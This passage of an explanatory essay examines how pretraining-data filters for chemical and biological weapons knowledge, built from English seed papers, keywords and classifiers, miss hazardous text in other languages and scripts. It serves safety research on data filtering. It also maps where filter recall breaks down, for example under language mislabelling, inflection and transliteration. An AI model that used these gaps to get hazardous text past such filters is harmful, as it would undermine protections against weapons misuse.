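# How well hazard filters built from English catch dangerous text in other languages

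## How a hazard filter works and where English enters it

A hazard filter removes dangerous technical text from a language model's training data before training. Most of this text concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The filters that developers have described publicly start from English scientific papers, keywords and test questions. But many models learn from text in dozens of languages, and a laboratory method that appears in an English paper can also appear in a Russian one. How much of that text a filter catches depends on its components.

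A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining. Developers gather a corpus, a very large body of text from web pages, scientific papers, encyclopedias and forums. They cut it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. In learning to predict well, the model learns facts as well as grammar, including dangerous facts. In one of the shorter rounds of training that follow, developers usually teach the model to refuse dangerous requests.

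Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place. Users find prompts that get around it, and anyone who can download a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) can train the refusals away. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, argues for filtering on the grounds that a model that does not know how to make a bomb is little help to a bomb-maker even if it never refuses. Developers could also try to erase the knowledge after pretraining, a technique called unlearning. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a report on experiments at the AI company Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) prefer filtering because unlearning methods struggle to remove all the harmful content without damaging other abilities. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), most of the companies that build the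 most capable models now do some basic data filtering for safety.

### Recall, precision and the threshold

Nobody can read a corpus of several hundred million documents, so a program has to filter it, and the program will miss some hazardous documents and remove some harmless ones. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter catches. Precision is the share of removed documents that are hazardous. Suppose a corpus of one million documents contains 1,000 hazardous ones, and a filter removes 2,000 documents, of which 800 are hazardous. Its recall is 800/1,000, or 80%, and its precision is 800/2,000, or 40%. The model will still train on the 200 hazardous documents the filter missed, and the developer loses 1,200 harmless ones.

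Researchers often combine the two numbers into F1, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 is about 53%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, which stops a useless filter from scoring well. A filter that deleted the entire corpus would have perfect recall, but its precision would be 0.1% and its F1 about 0.2%. But F1 treats both kinds of error as equally bad, and a developer worried about weapons may care much more about the 200 documents that got through.

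Developers usually start with seed documents, which are examples of the text they want the filter to remove. They can use the seeds to derive a list of keywords that mark a document for removal or closer inspection, or to train a classifier, a model that scores how likely each document is to be hazardous. A filter that uses a classifier removes documents that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall and normally lowers precision.

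Precision is fairly easy to estimate, because someone can read a sample of what the filter removed. Recall is much harder, because the misses are scattered among millions of unread documents. Lawyers had this problem decades ago when searching company files for evidence. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, recount a 1985 study by David Blair and M. E. Maron in which legal teams refined their keyword searches until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. On average they had found 20%, although their precision was 79%.

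### From seed papers to a filtered corpus

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter in enough detail to follow it from start to finish. The researchers, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, restricted their work to biology.

Their seeds come from WMDP, a public multiple-choice test in English used as a stand-in for weapons-related knowledge. Its questions are about subjects close to dangerous ones but are not dangerous themselves. The test is accompanied by 24,453 biomedical papers that contain this stand-in knowledge and 66,360 papers on general biology for contrast.

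O'Brien and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, to list scientific terms from each seed paper that would rarely appear in ordinary text. (According to their main text, they did this for all 24,453 papers; according to the appendix, only for the 15,231 set aside for training.) They then used the same model to check each term on its own and discard those without a link to biological risk. Of the remaining terms, they kept only those with at least 40% of their occurrences in the hazardous papers, which left 6,178. The terms range from narrow ones such as "phlebovirus", a genus of viruses, to everyday laboratory vocabulary such as "bioinformatics", "vertebrate cells" and the brand name of a DNA extraction kit.

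A program then searches every document in the corpus for these terms, which takes little compute because it only compares strings of characters. Documents with two or more terms go on to the next stage. The main text gives this threshold as "two or more" in one sentence and "more than two" in another, but the appendix on filter variants confirms that it is two or more. Documents with fewer than two terms stay in the training data without further checks. They made up 91.58% of the pretraining documents, or about 375 million out of 410 million.

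Documents with two or more terms can go on to a classifier built on ModernBERT-Large, an encoder (a language model that turns text into vectors, or lists of numbers). O'Brien and colleagues trained the classifier on 198,184 labelled documents, 67,517 of them hazardous. They had Llama 3.3 70B label about 75,000 ordinary web documents. Nearly all the original papers were formal science, but the same knowledge might appear in a lecture or a news story, so they had a smaller Llama model rewrite papers as lectures, articles and exams. The encoder can take in 8,192 tokens at a time, so the filter splits longer documents into chunks and removes the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold.

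That threshold is 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the filter removes a document even when the classifier gives it little more than a 1% probability of being hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model with the threshold at 0.5, and the filter then removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents.

A drawing in the conference version of the paper, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), follows three sentences through the two stages. A remark that Albert Camus was a philosopher contains no listed term and passes. Advice to cover your cough contains the word "pathogens", goes to the classifier, gets a low score and stays. A sentence that begins to list the steps for creating a pathogen goes to the classifier and gets a high score, so the filter removes it. (The drawing simplifies, since one term is enough to escalate a sentence there.)

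O'Brien and colleagues used the classifier less for the paper's main models than this suggests. Training had a main phase of 500 billion tokens and a final "annealing" phase of 50 billion tokens richer in science and instructions. In the main phase, they removed every document with two or more keywords, 8.42% of the total, without using the classifier. Their "strong" filter did the same in the annealing phase, while their "weak" filter used the classifier there to keep harmless documents that the keywords had flagged. They also trained models using both stages throughout. Each model has 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

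The results below combine figures from the paper and from EleutherAI's model card for *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*. The multiple-choice column uses 868 WMDP biology questions that other models could not guess from the answer options alone. In the "cloze" test, the model never sees the four options together, and its answer is the one it rates most probable. Random guessing scores 25% on both.

| Filter | WMDP multiple choice | WMDP cloze | General knowledge |
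|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keyword list alone, both phases ("strong") | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keyword list alone, then both stages in annealing ("weak") | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages throughout, threshold 0.0105 | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Both stages throughout, threshold 0.5 | 38.0% | 29.4% | 55.8% |

On the cloze test, filtering lowers the models' scores to about chance, with little loss of performance elsewhere. On multiple choice, the models stay about ten points above chance, either because some knowledge survives or because the answer options still contain clues. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology papers, the models' scores rose but stayed below those of the unfiltered model. Filtering does not prevent a model from using hazardous text that someone puts in the prompt.

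The test somewhat favours the filter. The seed collection includes the papers that the WMDP questions are based on, so the keywords match those questions unusually well.

The paper gives recall figures for the keyword list only. On documents from the WMDP collection, recall was 98.02% and precision was 58.28%. When O'Brien and colleagues added web documents to the evaluation, recall was 98.21% and precision fell to 44.02%. But they drew those web documents from ones the keyword list had already flagged, so a hazardous web page with fewer than two keywords could never count as a miss. The 98% is a fair estimate for English biomedical papers like the seeds, but we can infer little from it about the rest of the web. They did not measure recall on the actual corpus, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. They argue instead that recall must have been high enough because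 WMDP scores fell so far.

Low precision is easier to see. Both stages caught documents such as a news report on oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic and a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short.

### Scoring every document

The filter that Chen and colleagues at Anthropic settled on had no keyword stage. They wanted a classifier that could score the whole corpus and compared several methods that needed very different amounts of compute.

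The method that needed the least computation was string matching, which measured how densely a list of names associated with CBRN harm occurs in a document. The next was fastText, a fast, simple classifier that learns from single words and pairs of neighbouring words and otherwise ignores word order. A third method fine-tuned a small language model, training it further on examples labelled for this task. Another gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, written rules about harmful content and prompted it to flag violations. This method had two versions with different rules. The remaining method, holdout loss, compares the predictions of an ordinary model with those of a "canary" model trained on a lot of hazardous text. If the canary predicts a document much better than the ordinary model, the document probably resembles the hazardous text.

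They had no labelled documents for comparing these methods, so they generated some. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training answered WMDP questions, and its answers became the hazardous documents. The standard Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general test of academic knowledge, and its answers became the harmless ones. The prompted model reached an F1 of 0.96 on this set, and the small fine-tuned model reached 0.94. They left string matching out of the comparison because its list covers only some kinds of harm. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over an entire corpus would have cost too much, so they used the small model to scan it.

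They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. With the threshold at 0.939, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction, which is correct if one counts only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Performance on general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly. The effect is real, though two thirds of the measured knowledge remained. The result cannot be compared directly with those of O'Brien and colleagues, who used different models and test questions, and the two thresholds are not comparable because each belongs to a different classifier.

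A result from Chen and colleagues is a reason to be cautious about F1 scores on synthetic documents. They added the prompted model, which had scored best on the test set, as an extra step after the fine-tuned one, and WMDP accuracy rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. They also read samples of what their classifier had flagged and found that these matched the harmful content they were looking for, but this checks only precision and doesn't show what the classifier missed.

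### Why losses multiply

When a filter has two stages in a row, a simple rule gives its total recall. Let *H* be the number of hazardous documents in the corpus, *K* the number of those that the keyword list flags, and *C* the number of those *K* that the classifier then scores above the threshold. The filter catches *C* out of *H*, and

*C*/*H* = (*K*/*H*) × (*C*/*K*)

So total recall equals the keyword stage's recall times the classifier's recall on what reaches it. Grossman and Cormack apply the same rule to legal searches, where keywords select documents and people then review them. If each step finds 70% of the relevant documents that reach it, the two together find 49%. With keywords, a classifier and human reviewers in sequence, each at 85%, total recall is 61%. Dropping the keywords raises it to 72%, so they advise against putting keywords before a classifier unless cost makes it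 necessary.

The keyword stage also limits the filter's total recall. If the keyword list flagged 20% of the hazardous documents in a language, total recall would be 20% with a perfect classifier and 10% with one that recognised half of the hazardous documents it received. Improving the classifier would not recover the other 80%, because those documents never reach it.

The factor *C*/*K* describes the classifier's performance on documents that contain keywords, which may well be easier to recognise than hazardous documents in general. A recall figure from a separate test of the classifier may therefore be the wrong value to use for it. The rule also needs separate values of *H*, *K* and *C* for each language, so the 98% that O'Brien and colleagues report for English papers cannot be used as *K*/*H* for Hindi.

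If the keyword list acts alone, as in the main training phase of *Deep Ignorance*, total recall is *K*/*H*. If a filter removes a document whenever either the keywords or the classifier flags it, total recall is at least as high as the better of the two would achieve alone. Chen and colleagues tried this with their list of names and saw no consistent benefit, possibly because the classifier already caught most of the documents the names would flag.

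### The English parts

A script is a writing system, such as Latin, Cyrillic, Arabic or Devanagari. Languages and scripts do not correspond one to one. Hausa, a West African language with tens of millions of speakers, has a Latin spelling and an older Arabic one. A low-resource language is one with little digital text or labelled data. Hausa counts as low-resource despite its many speakers, and so does Kabyle, a Berber language of northern Algeria.

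English enters a hazard filter in five places, starting with the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained on DCLM, a collection of English web pages, and EleutherAI warns that the resulting models work only in English. The web pages had already been sorted by language before the filter ran, so it processed hardly any text in other languages.

English also enters through the seeds. WMDP's papers are in English, so anything a filter derives from them inherits the vocabulary and habits of English-language science. This affects keywords most directly, because string matching requires the same characters in the same order. The Russian word for "virus", "вирус", sounds nearly the same but is encoded with entirely different characters, so the English keyword won't match it.

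English also enters through the encoder. ModernBERT's training text was mostly English, and O'Brien and colleagues then trained their classifier on top of it with English documents. Anthropic's classifier is built on a small language model instead of ModernBERT, and Chen and colleagues do not say which languages its training examples were in.

Finally, English enters through the test sets. WMDP and MMLU, both in English, supplied the questions behind Anthropic's synthetic documents and were also used to test the finished models. The argument that a large enough fall in WMDP scores implies high enough recall makes sense for *Deep Ignorance*, where the corpus and the test are in the same language. For a model also trained on Hindi or Hausa, the same fall would mainly reflect how well the filter had caught hazardous text in English.

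## Sorting documents by language before filtering

A web crawl mixes pages in hundreds of languages. Early on, developers usually run a program that labels each document by language, then split the corpus into one stream per language. Later filters run on these streams, so a hazardous document can be missed because of how it was sorted. The program may put the document in the wrong stream, the document may mix two languages and fit neither stream well, or its stream may have no hazard filter.

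### How a language labeller works

Language identification is the automatic labelling of documents by language. The labeller has to process billions of documents, so it is usually small and fast. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) rejected labellers built on transformers, the architecture behind large language models, because they were too slow and required too much computation.

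A fastText-style labeller has a learned vector for each short sequence of characters. It averages the vectors of all the sequences in a document and turns the average into a score for each language it was trained on. The scores add up to 1. The language with the highest score becomes the label, and that score serves as the labeller's confidence. If a document is in a language that wasn't in the training data, the labeller still assigns it one of the languages that was.

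A single sequence of letters can mislead a language labeller. *Language ID in the Wild* (Caswell, Breiner and colleagues, 2020) describes a labeller that mistook English sentences containing the word "essay" for Oromo, a language of Ethiopia, because of the sequence "essa".

Developers use a confidence cut-off to remove documents whose language is uncertain. *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019) assigned each page to its most probable language if the score was above 0.5, and discarded it otherwise.

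Language sorting for an English corpus keeps only the pages classified as English. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, built DCLM, the collection that O'Brien and colleagues later filtered, from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They adopted the cleaning rules of an older English corpus, RefinedWeb, which has an English cut-off of 0.65 according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024). A Russian page about pathogens is removed before it can reach either the hazard filter or the model, so for an English-only model, the sorting step is itself a crude but rather effective hazard filter for every other language.

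Language labellers handle ordinary English well. In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) tested theirs on English texts from nine countries, and it recognised every document at a cut-off of 0.5. Technical text is harder to label. The researchers who built *MathPile* (2023), a mathematics corpus, found that their labeller rejected many English documents because they were full of mathematical symbols, so they lowered the cut-off to 0.3 for scientific papers and 0.1 for Wikipedia. Pages full of chemical formulas or gene sequences could plausibly cause the same problem.

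A multilingual corpus may be built from documents that an English corpus discards. Penedo and colleagues started FineWeb-2 from the roughly 60% of Common Crawl documents that had scored below 0.65 for English. They then ran GlotLID, a labeller with 1,880 labels that also separates scripts, so Arabic in Arabic letters and Arabic in Latin letters go to different streams. The resulting corpus has about 5 billion documents in 1,868 combinations of language and script. *FLUX* (2026) uses the same 0.65 cut-off and also sends the documents below it to a multilingual partition.

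A single cut-off score of about 0.75 would have removed 2.5% of the documents labelled Russian, 6.6% of the Turkish, 10.7% of the French and 30% of the Hindi. Penedo and colleagues instead set each language's cut-off one standard deviation below its median score, with a minimum of 0.3 and a maximum of 0.9. This gave Russian a cut-off of 0.9 and Swahili one of 0.3, which still removed 64% of the documents labelled Swahili.

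The cut-off also affects safety, because documents that fall below it are dropped from the corpus and the model never trains on them. A low cut-off keeps more of the scarce text in small languages, but it also lets in more misclassified documents.

### Documents with the wrong label

Published accuracy figures for labellers tend to come from clean text. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) asked native speakers to mark the language of lines from real web pages in 109 languages, then tested eight labellers on those lines. Across the languages it supports, GlotLID had an average F1 of 96.5 on professionally translated text but 68.6 on the web pages. The web average fell to 60.4 when it included unsupported languages, which always score zero. Each language counts equally in these averages, so the small ones pull them down. The researchers used existing labellers to find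 the pages, so text that no labeller recognises was unlikely to be included, and the true figures may well be worse.

Even a good labeller produces bad streams for rare languages. Let *x* be a language's share of the crawl, *r* the labeller's recall for it, and *f* the share of all other documents that wrongly get its label. The precision of the stream is

precision = *x* × *r* / (*x* × *r* + (1 − *x*) × *f*)

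Suppose a crawl of 100 million documents has 10,000 in some small language. The labeller correctly identifies 95% of them, but also gives that language's label to 0.1% of everything else. The documents with that label then include 9,500 correct ones and about 100,000 wrong ones, a precision of under 9%.

Real streams can be worse than that. Penedo and colleagues had native speakers check 2,000 documents in each of three streams. Only 2.10% of the documents labelled Gilaki, a language of northern Iran, were in Gilaki. The share was 1.75% for Moroccan Arabic and 69.45% for Bavarian. A clean-up that kept mainly documents containing words typical of the language raised the share to 94.90% for Bavarian and 27.21% for Gilaki, but only to 4.14% for Moroccan Arabic. They applied this clean-up only where their word lists suggested that more than 10% of a stream was in other languages, which was true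 for about a third of 1,900 languages.

Documents sorted into the wrong language can escape the hazard filter meant for them. At one stage of the work, the stream for Dagbani, a language of Ghana with about a million native speakers, held two terabytes of text, most of it English and German. A rule requiring common Dagbani words should have removed that text, but the word list included English words because it came from a Dagbani Wikipedia full of untranslated English articles. With a corrected list, the rule removed over 99% of the stream. Penedo and colleagues noticed the problem because two terabytes is implausibly large for Dagbani. A few thousand English pages would have been easier to overlook, and a developer who runs an English hazard filter only on the English stream would never check them. Likewise, many of the documents wrongly labelled Bavarian are probably German, and a filter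 run only on the German stream would miss them.

Errors in the other direction are also common. According to *ConLID* (2025), most mistakes label a text as a different, high-resource language, and texts in one variety of Ecuadorian Quichua received 15 different labels. A hazardous document in Quichua could therefore be sent to a Spanish filter, and the resulting score would mean very little.

Mislabelling seems to be a small problem for languages with more text. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) had an AI agent write search rules for faults in the 26.5 million Slovak documents of FineWeb-2, and a native speaker checked samples. The rule for Czech text labelled as Slovak matched 0.12% of documents, or about 32,000, but the speaker confirmed a fault in only about half of the 17 sampled. They did not measure how much the rule missed. Other labellers disagreed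 with the Slovak label on 3.12% of documents, which is a rough indication of how many are in doubt. Czech and Slovak are also so similar that a Slovak filter may catch a good deal of hazardous Czech text.

*Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (Signoroni and Rychlý, 2026) describes a 2022 study in which Kreutzer and colleagues had people read 100 samples from each of 205 language corpora. They found mislabelled languages and unusable text, above all in the smaller corpora. In one collection of sentence pairs in English and Lombard, a language of northern Italy, only 12% were usable translations. The other 88% includes bad translations as well as text in the wrong language, so it doesn't measure labelling errors alone.

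### Documents in more than one language

A language labeller normally gives a whole document one label, even a Russian laboratory report with an English abstract. If it labels the report English, an English classifier has to process text that is mostly Russian. If it labels the report Russian and there is no Russian filter, the whole report passes unchecked, including the English abstract.

Mixed-language documents occur in real corpora. In the Slovak corpus, a rule for text that switches between Czech and Slovak matched about 45,000 documents (0.17%), and the native speaker confirmed a fault in 17 of the 21 sampled. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues had to remove many English lines from pages in other languages.

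Filters that average language scores across a document can miss long passages in other languages. According to Albalak and colleagues, the developers of Dolma, an English corpus, score each paragraph of a book for English and remove the book only if the average is below 0.5. A book with 60% of its paragraphs in clear English and 40% in clear French would average about 0.6, so all of its French would stay.

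But mixing languages within a document can also help the filter. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* removes whole documents, so if it flagged an English passage as hazardous, it would also remove the surrounding Russian text.

### Languages without a filter: the case of Apertus

Correctly identifying a document's language doesn't help if there is no filter for that language. The clearest public example is Apertus, a pair of language models that Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (*Apertus*, 2025) trained them on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. About 40% of the data was in languages other than English, and most of the multilingual text came from FineWeb-2.

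The Apertus filter targets toxicity rather than weapons knowledge. Its example documents are rated for violence and abuse, and for bias based on race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, or ability. A calm, technical description of how to make a nerve agent needn't contain any of these. Apertus is relevant here as evidence of how developers treat many languages at once.

The filter covers English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese. There were few toxic examples, so Hernández-Cano and colleagues counted a document as toxic if it scored above zero on any kind of harm. For Chinese, they added a set of sexist comments. They then balanced the examples in each language so that half were toxic, and set aside 10% for validation.

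The classifier uses XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder, to turn a document into a vector, and a small two-layer neural network to turn the vector into a toxicity score. All nine languages share the encoder, but each has its own network. Hernández-Cano and colleagues scored the web documents in each language and removed the highest-scoring 5%.

Everything else in FineWeb-2 was included without a toxicity check. Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) built a searchable index of more than half of the training data and looked up names of chemical agents in it. Their paper, *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, confirms that data in low-resource languages stayed "as is". But the unchecked languages also include Russian, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, which have plenty of text on the web and scientific literatures of their own.

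Hernández-Cano and colleagues justify sparing the small languages on the grounds that the amount of available text drops off quickly after the largest ones. Losing 5% of the documents is a substantial loss for a language that has only a few thousand. Sparing these languages may be sensible when filtering for toxicity, but it would be harder to defend for weapons knowledge, since a single useful document can matter. Very small languages probably have few such documents, though. In 70% of FineWeb-2's language-script combinations, more than half of the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites.

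Some English text skipped the filter too. Hernández-Cano and colleagues exempted code, mathematics and two English collections (FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Edu) because a topic filter or an educational filter had already selected them. FineWeb-Edu supplied the English web text for the first 5 trillion tokens of training. The same exemption would be unsafe for a hazard filter, because text about pathogens and toxins is often educational.

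### A fixed percentage or a fixed score

The 5% rule takes no account of how much toxic text a language actually contains. The same rule could serve in a hazard filter, and its limits follow from simple arithmetic. If a share *h* of a stream is hazardous and the filter removes the top 5%, then even a classifier that ranks every hazardous document above every harmless one cannot do better than this:

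| Hazardous share of the stream (*h*) | Highest possible recall | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% | 2% |
| 1% | 100% | 20% |
| 5% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 50% | 100% |
| 20% | 25% | 100% |

The rule deletes mostly harmless text when hazards are rare. In a stream of Bible verses, for example, it would delete 5% of the verses. If more than 5% of a stream is hazardous, the rule must leave some of the hazardous text in. Weapons-related text is rare on the web as a whole, so deleting harmless text is the more likely problem there, but a stream drawn mainly from scientific papers could be different.

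Under this rule, the removal rate also can't show whether the classifier works. A classifier that ranked documents at random would still remove exactly 5% of them, the same share as a perfect classifier, but would catch only about 5% of the hazardous ones.

Its advantage is that the classifier only has to rank documents sensibly within each language. A fixed score threshold, as in *Deep Ignorance*, can remove more where there is more to remove, but using one threshold everywhere assumes that a score means the same in every language. FineWeb-2's language scores, which come from a related task, suggest that this assumption may fail, since the same cut-off removes far more Hindi than Russian. If a classifier gives hazardous Hausa documents systematically lower scores than English ones, a threshold chosen on English will let more of the Hausa documents through.

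Even equally good classifiers would not fully solve this, because the share of documents with a given score that are hazardous depends on how common hazards are. Suppose a classifier is trained on examples of which half are positive, as those for Apertus were, and that in such a mix 90% of the documents scoring 0.9 are hazardous. In a stream where 1% of documents are hazardous, only about 8% of those scoring 0.9 would be, and where 0.1% are hazardous, about 0.9% would be.

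A developer could set a separate hazard threshold for each language, as Penedo and colleagues did for language labels. They could check their thresholds by training small models on the resulting data and testing them in nine languages. But to choose hazard thresholds, a developer would need labelled hazardous documents in every language, and the published filters start from English ones.

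## Keyword lists in other languages and scripts

Even if a language labeller correctly puts a Russian paper on anthrax into the Russian stream, a developer who searches that stream with the English keyword list will find very little. A Russian keyword list would help, but less than one might expect, because every step of string matching relies on conventions of written English. The program first normalises the text to remove trivial differences in typing, then splits it into words and compares them with the list.

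### Normalising, splitting and comparing

Normalising usually means converting capitals to lower case, and often replacing accented letters with plain ones. The index that Altemir Mariñas and colleagues built to search the Apertus training data does both. Removing accents lets a search for the French "glycérine" find pages that omit the accent, but it also merges words that differ only by an accent. It still misses spellings such as "Zuerich", which Germans without an umlaut key write for "Zürich", because removing the accent from "Zürich" gives "zurich".

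Letters from different scripts can look the same but have different character codes, as the Latin C and O and the Cyrillic С and О do. A Russian typist who writes CO2 without changing the keyboard layout produces a formula that looks right, but a search for the Latin version won't find it.

The next step, splitting, is easy in English because spaces separate the words. Chinese, Japanese and Thai normally have no spaces between words, so a program that splits at spaces treats a whole clause as one word. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022), which used word lists to find offensive language in translations, names this as a limitation of such lists. German and Finnish use spaces but join nouns into compounds, so a program that compares whole words will not find "Milzbrand" (anthrax) in "Milzbrandsporen" (anthrax spores).

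Searching for keywords anywhere inside a word can catch compounds, but it also makes short keywords match by accident. Markov, Liu and Vagner (2021), in *Regular Expressions for Fast-response COVID-19 Text Classification*, describe how Facebook used keyword patterns to recognise posts about the pandemic. They required a word boundary around short terms because "sars" also matches inside "tsars" and "cov" inside "covariance". The same requirement would miss keywords inside German compounds. Spaces can also be unreliable. In Bengali, a space inside the word for "corona" turns it into words meaning "do not".

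Matching whole words fails when their endings change. An English noun has few forms, though even an English list can miss a variant. The list of O'Brien and colleagues contains "in situ hybridisation", which won't match the American spelling with a *z*. Finnish nouns are far harder to match. According to *VerChol* (2026), a paper on tokenizers, a Finnish noun can take any of 15 or more case endings, combined with possessive endings, and more than a billion people speak languages that build words this way. Bantu languages such as Swahili and Zulu also add prefixes, so cutting off endings is not enough to find the root.

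One solution is to list every form of each word. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a machine translation project, produced lists of offensive terms in 200 languages. The median list has 143 entries, but the Czech one has 2,534 and the Polish one 2,004, largely because of inflection.

Another solution is stemming, in which a program cuts words down to a common root by rule, for example "running" to "run". The rules are specific to each language. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025), an earlier report on the same indexing work, describes applying English stemming to German, French and Italian text. English rules may help by chance, as when they cut the *-s* from the German genitive "Milzbrands", but they leave most Finnish case endings in place.

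Finally, a fuzzy search accepts words that differ from the keyword by one or two letters. In the earlier report, fuzzy searches of a small Swiss German collection returned an average of 520 hits per term, compared with 21 for phrase searches. The comparison is rough because the two methods handle terms of several words differently, and the report gives no precision figures for either. Some of the extra hits may be irrelevant, since in the report's own example a fuzzy search for "climat" can find "climax" as well as "climate".

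### Anthrax in four languages

The names for anthrax show how these problems combine. None of the four below resembles the English name. The German name means roughly "spleen gangrene", the Russian "Siberian ulcer" and the Finnish "spleen plague".

| Language | Dictionary form | Some other forms in ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| German | Milzbrand | Milzbrands, Milzbrandes, Milzbrandsporen (anthrax spores), Milzbrandimpfstoff (anthrax vaccine) |
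| Russian | сибирская язва | сибирской язвы, сибирской язве, сибирскую язву, сибирской язвой |
| Chinese | 炭疽 | 炭疽病 (the disease), 炭疽杆菌 (the bacterium) |
| Finnish | pernarutto | pernaruton, pernaruttoa, pernarutossa, pernarutosta, pernaruttoon, pernaruttorokote (anthrax vaccine) |

German is the easiest to match. A search for "milzbrand" inside longer words finds every form in the table, and some German texts also use "Anthrax", which the English keyword matches.

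The Russian name for anthrax, "сибирская язва", has five singular spellings across six grammatical cases, and the dictionary form matches only one of them. Technical writing often uses another, such as the genitive in "возбудитель сибирской язвы" ("the agent of anthrax"). Searching for the stems "сибирск" and "язв" finds all five, but the program must require them to appear in adjacent words, because the first stem alone would match anything Siberian and the second would match stomach ulcers. The pair still misses the adjective "сибиреязвенный", which combines the two words into one.

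Chinese words don't change their endings, so a search for the characters 炭疽 anywhere in the text finds all the forms in the table. A program that first splits the text into words might keep 炭疽杆菌 as a single word and then fail to match the shorter keyword. A list that contains only the longer term will miss texts from Taiwan, which use the traditional form of the third character, 桿. The shorter keyword will flag advice on growing chillies and mangoes, because 炭疽病 is also the name of a common group of plant diseases.

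Finnish can change the middle of a word as well as its ending. The double *t* of "pernarutto" (anthrax) stays in "pernaruttoa" and "pernaruttoon" but becomes single in "pernaruton" and "pernarutossa". A search for words beginning with "pernarutto" misses many of the forms, while one for "pernarut" finds them all. A fuzzy search that allows two edits would find "pernaruton" but not "pernarutossa", which is four edits away.

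Writers may also spell a name in another script. The Russian name for anthrax appears in Latin letters as "sibirskaya yazva", "sibirskaja jazva" or "sibirskaia iazva", depending on the convention, and forum users often follow none. *LDNOOBW V2*, a public list of obscene words in about 75 languages, includes Latin-letter versions of words in other scripts. A conversion program produces these versions, so the list misses words that people spell differently. Latin-letter words are also written in other scripts, as when "covid" becomes "ковид" in Kazakh.

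### What still matches

Some terms stay the same in translation. Biologists use Latin species names everywhere, so *Bacillus anthracis* looks the same in a German paper as in a Finnish one. Russian and Chinese papers often print it in Latin letters too, though perhaps only once before switching to the local name. A news story or forum post may leave out the Latin name.

Chemical formulas also usually stay the same across languages, apart from the lookalike letters. Registry numbers, which chemists use to identify substances in any language (water is 7732-18-5), are even more reliable, but they appear more often in catalogues and safety sheets than in accounts of laboratory work.

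O'Brien and colleagues published a random sample of 100 terms from their keyword list. Roughly a quarter are Latin names, codes, drug names or brand names that a German or Spanish paper would probably leave unchanged, such as the tick *Ixodes ricinus* and the HIV drug elvitegravir. Most of the others are English phrases like "inactivated vaccine" and "memory B cells", which would need translating. A Russian or Hindi paper would probably leave fewer terms unchanged than a German one.

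English words also appear in texts written mostly in other languages, and the Facebook work suggests that these words matter a great deal. Markov and colleagues used regular expressions, search patterns that can each match many spellings. One short pattern matches 48 spellings of "corona", including "korona" and "carona". They wrote narrow patterns for 66 languages, covering only names of the virus and the illness, and broader ones for 11 languages.

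People who had not worked on the patterns then labelled English posts. The narrow English pattern had a recall of 55.56% and a precision of 99.56%. The broad one raised recall to 93.58% and lowered precision to 94.99%. For the other languages there are only estimates. In Punjabi, moving from the narrow pattern to the broad one raised recall more than ninefold, and in Vietnamese more than threefold, mainly because the broad patterns included several English words. Recall cannot exceed 100%, so the narrow patterns must have caught at most about a tenth of the relevant Punjabi posts and a third of the Vietnamese ones. Both are well below the recall of over 50% that the paper's abstract gives for its 66 languages.

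The same results show that a careful keyword list can work outside English. Markov and colleagues estimate that their broad patterns had recall above 90% in Arabic, Russian, Indonesian and several other languages. But COVID-19 is an unusually easy subject because nearly every relevant post uses one of a few distinctive names. A hazard filter has to recognise many organisms, substances and methods, and someone writing a technical protocol doesn't have to name the weapon.

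### The effect of a two-term rule

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* requires a text to contain two listed terms. This lowers recall only slightly in English, but in other languages, a list that misses a moderate amount of dangerous text when one term is enough can miss far more when two are required.

Suppose a document contains six relevant terms, and the keyword list recognises each one independently with probability *q*. The chance that it recognises none is (1 − *q*)^6, and the chance that it recognises exactly one is 6*q*(1 − *q*)^5. The filter flags the document in all other cases, so

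P(flagged) = 1 − (1 − *q*)^6 − 6*q*(1 − *q*)^5

The table also gives results for documents with three and with twenty relevant terms, which follow from the same reasoning.

| Chance of recognising a term (*q*) | 3 relevant terms | 6 relevant terms | 20 relevant terms |
|---|---|---|---|
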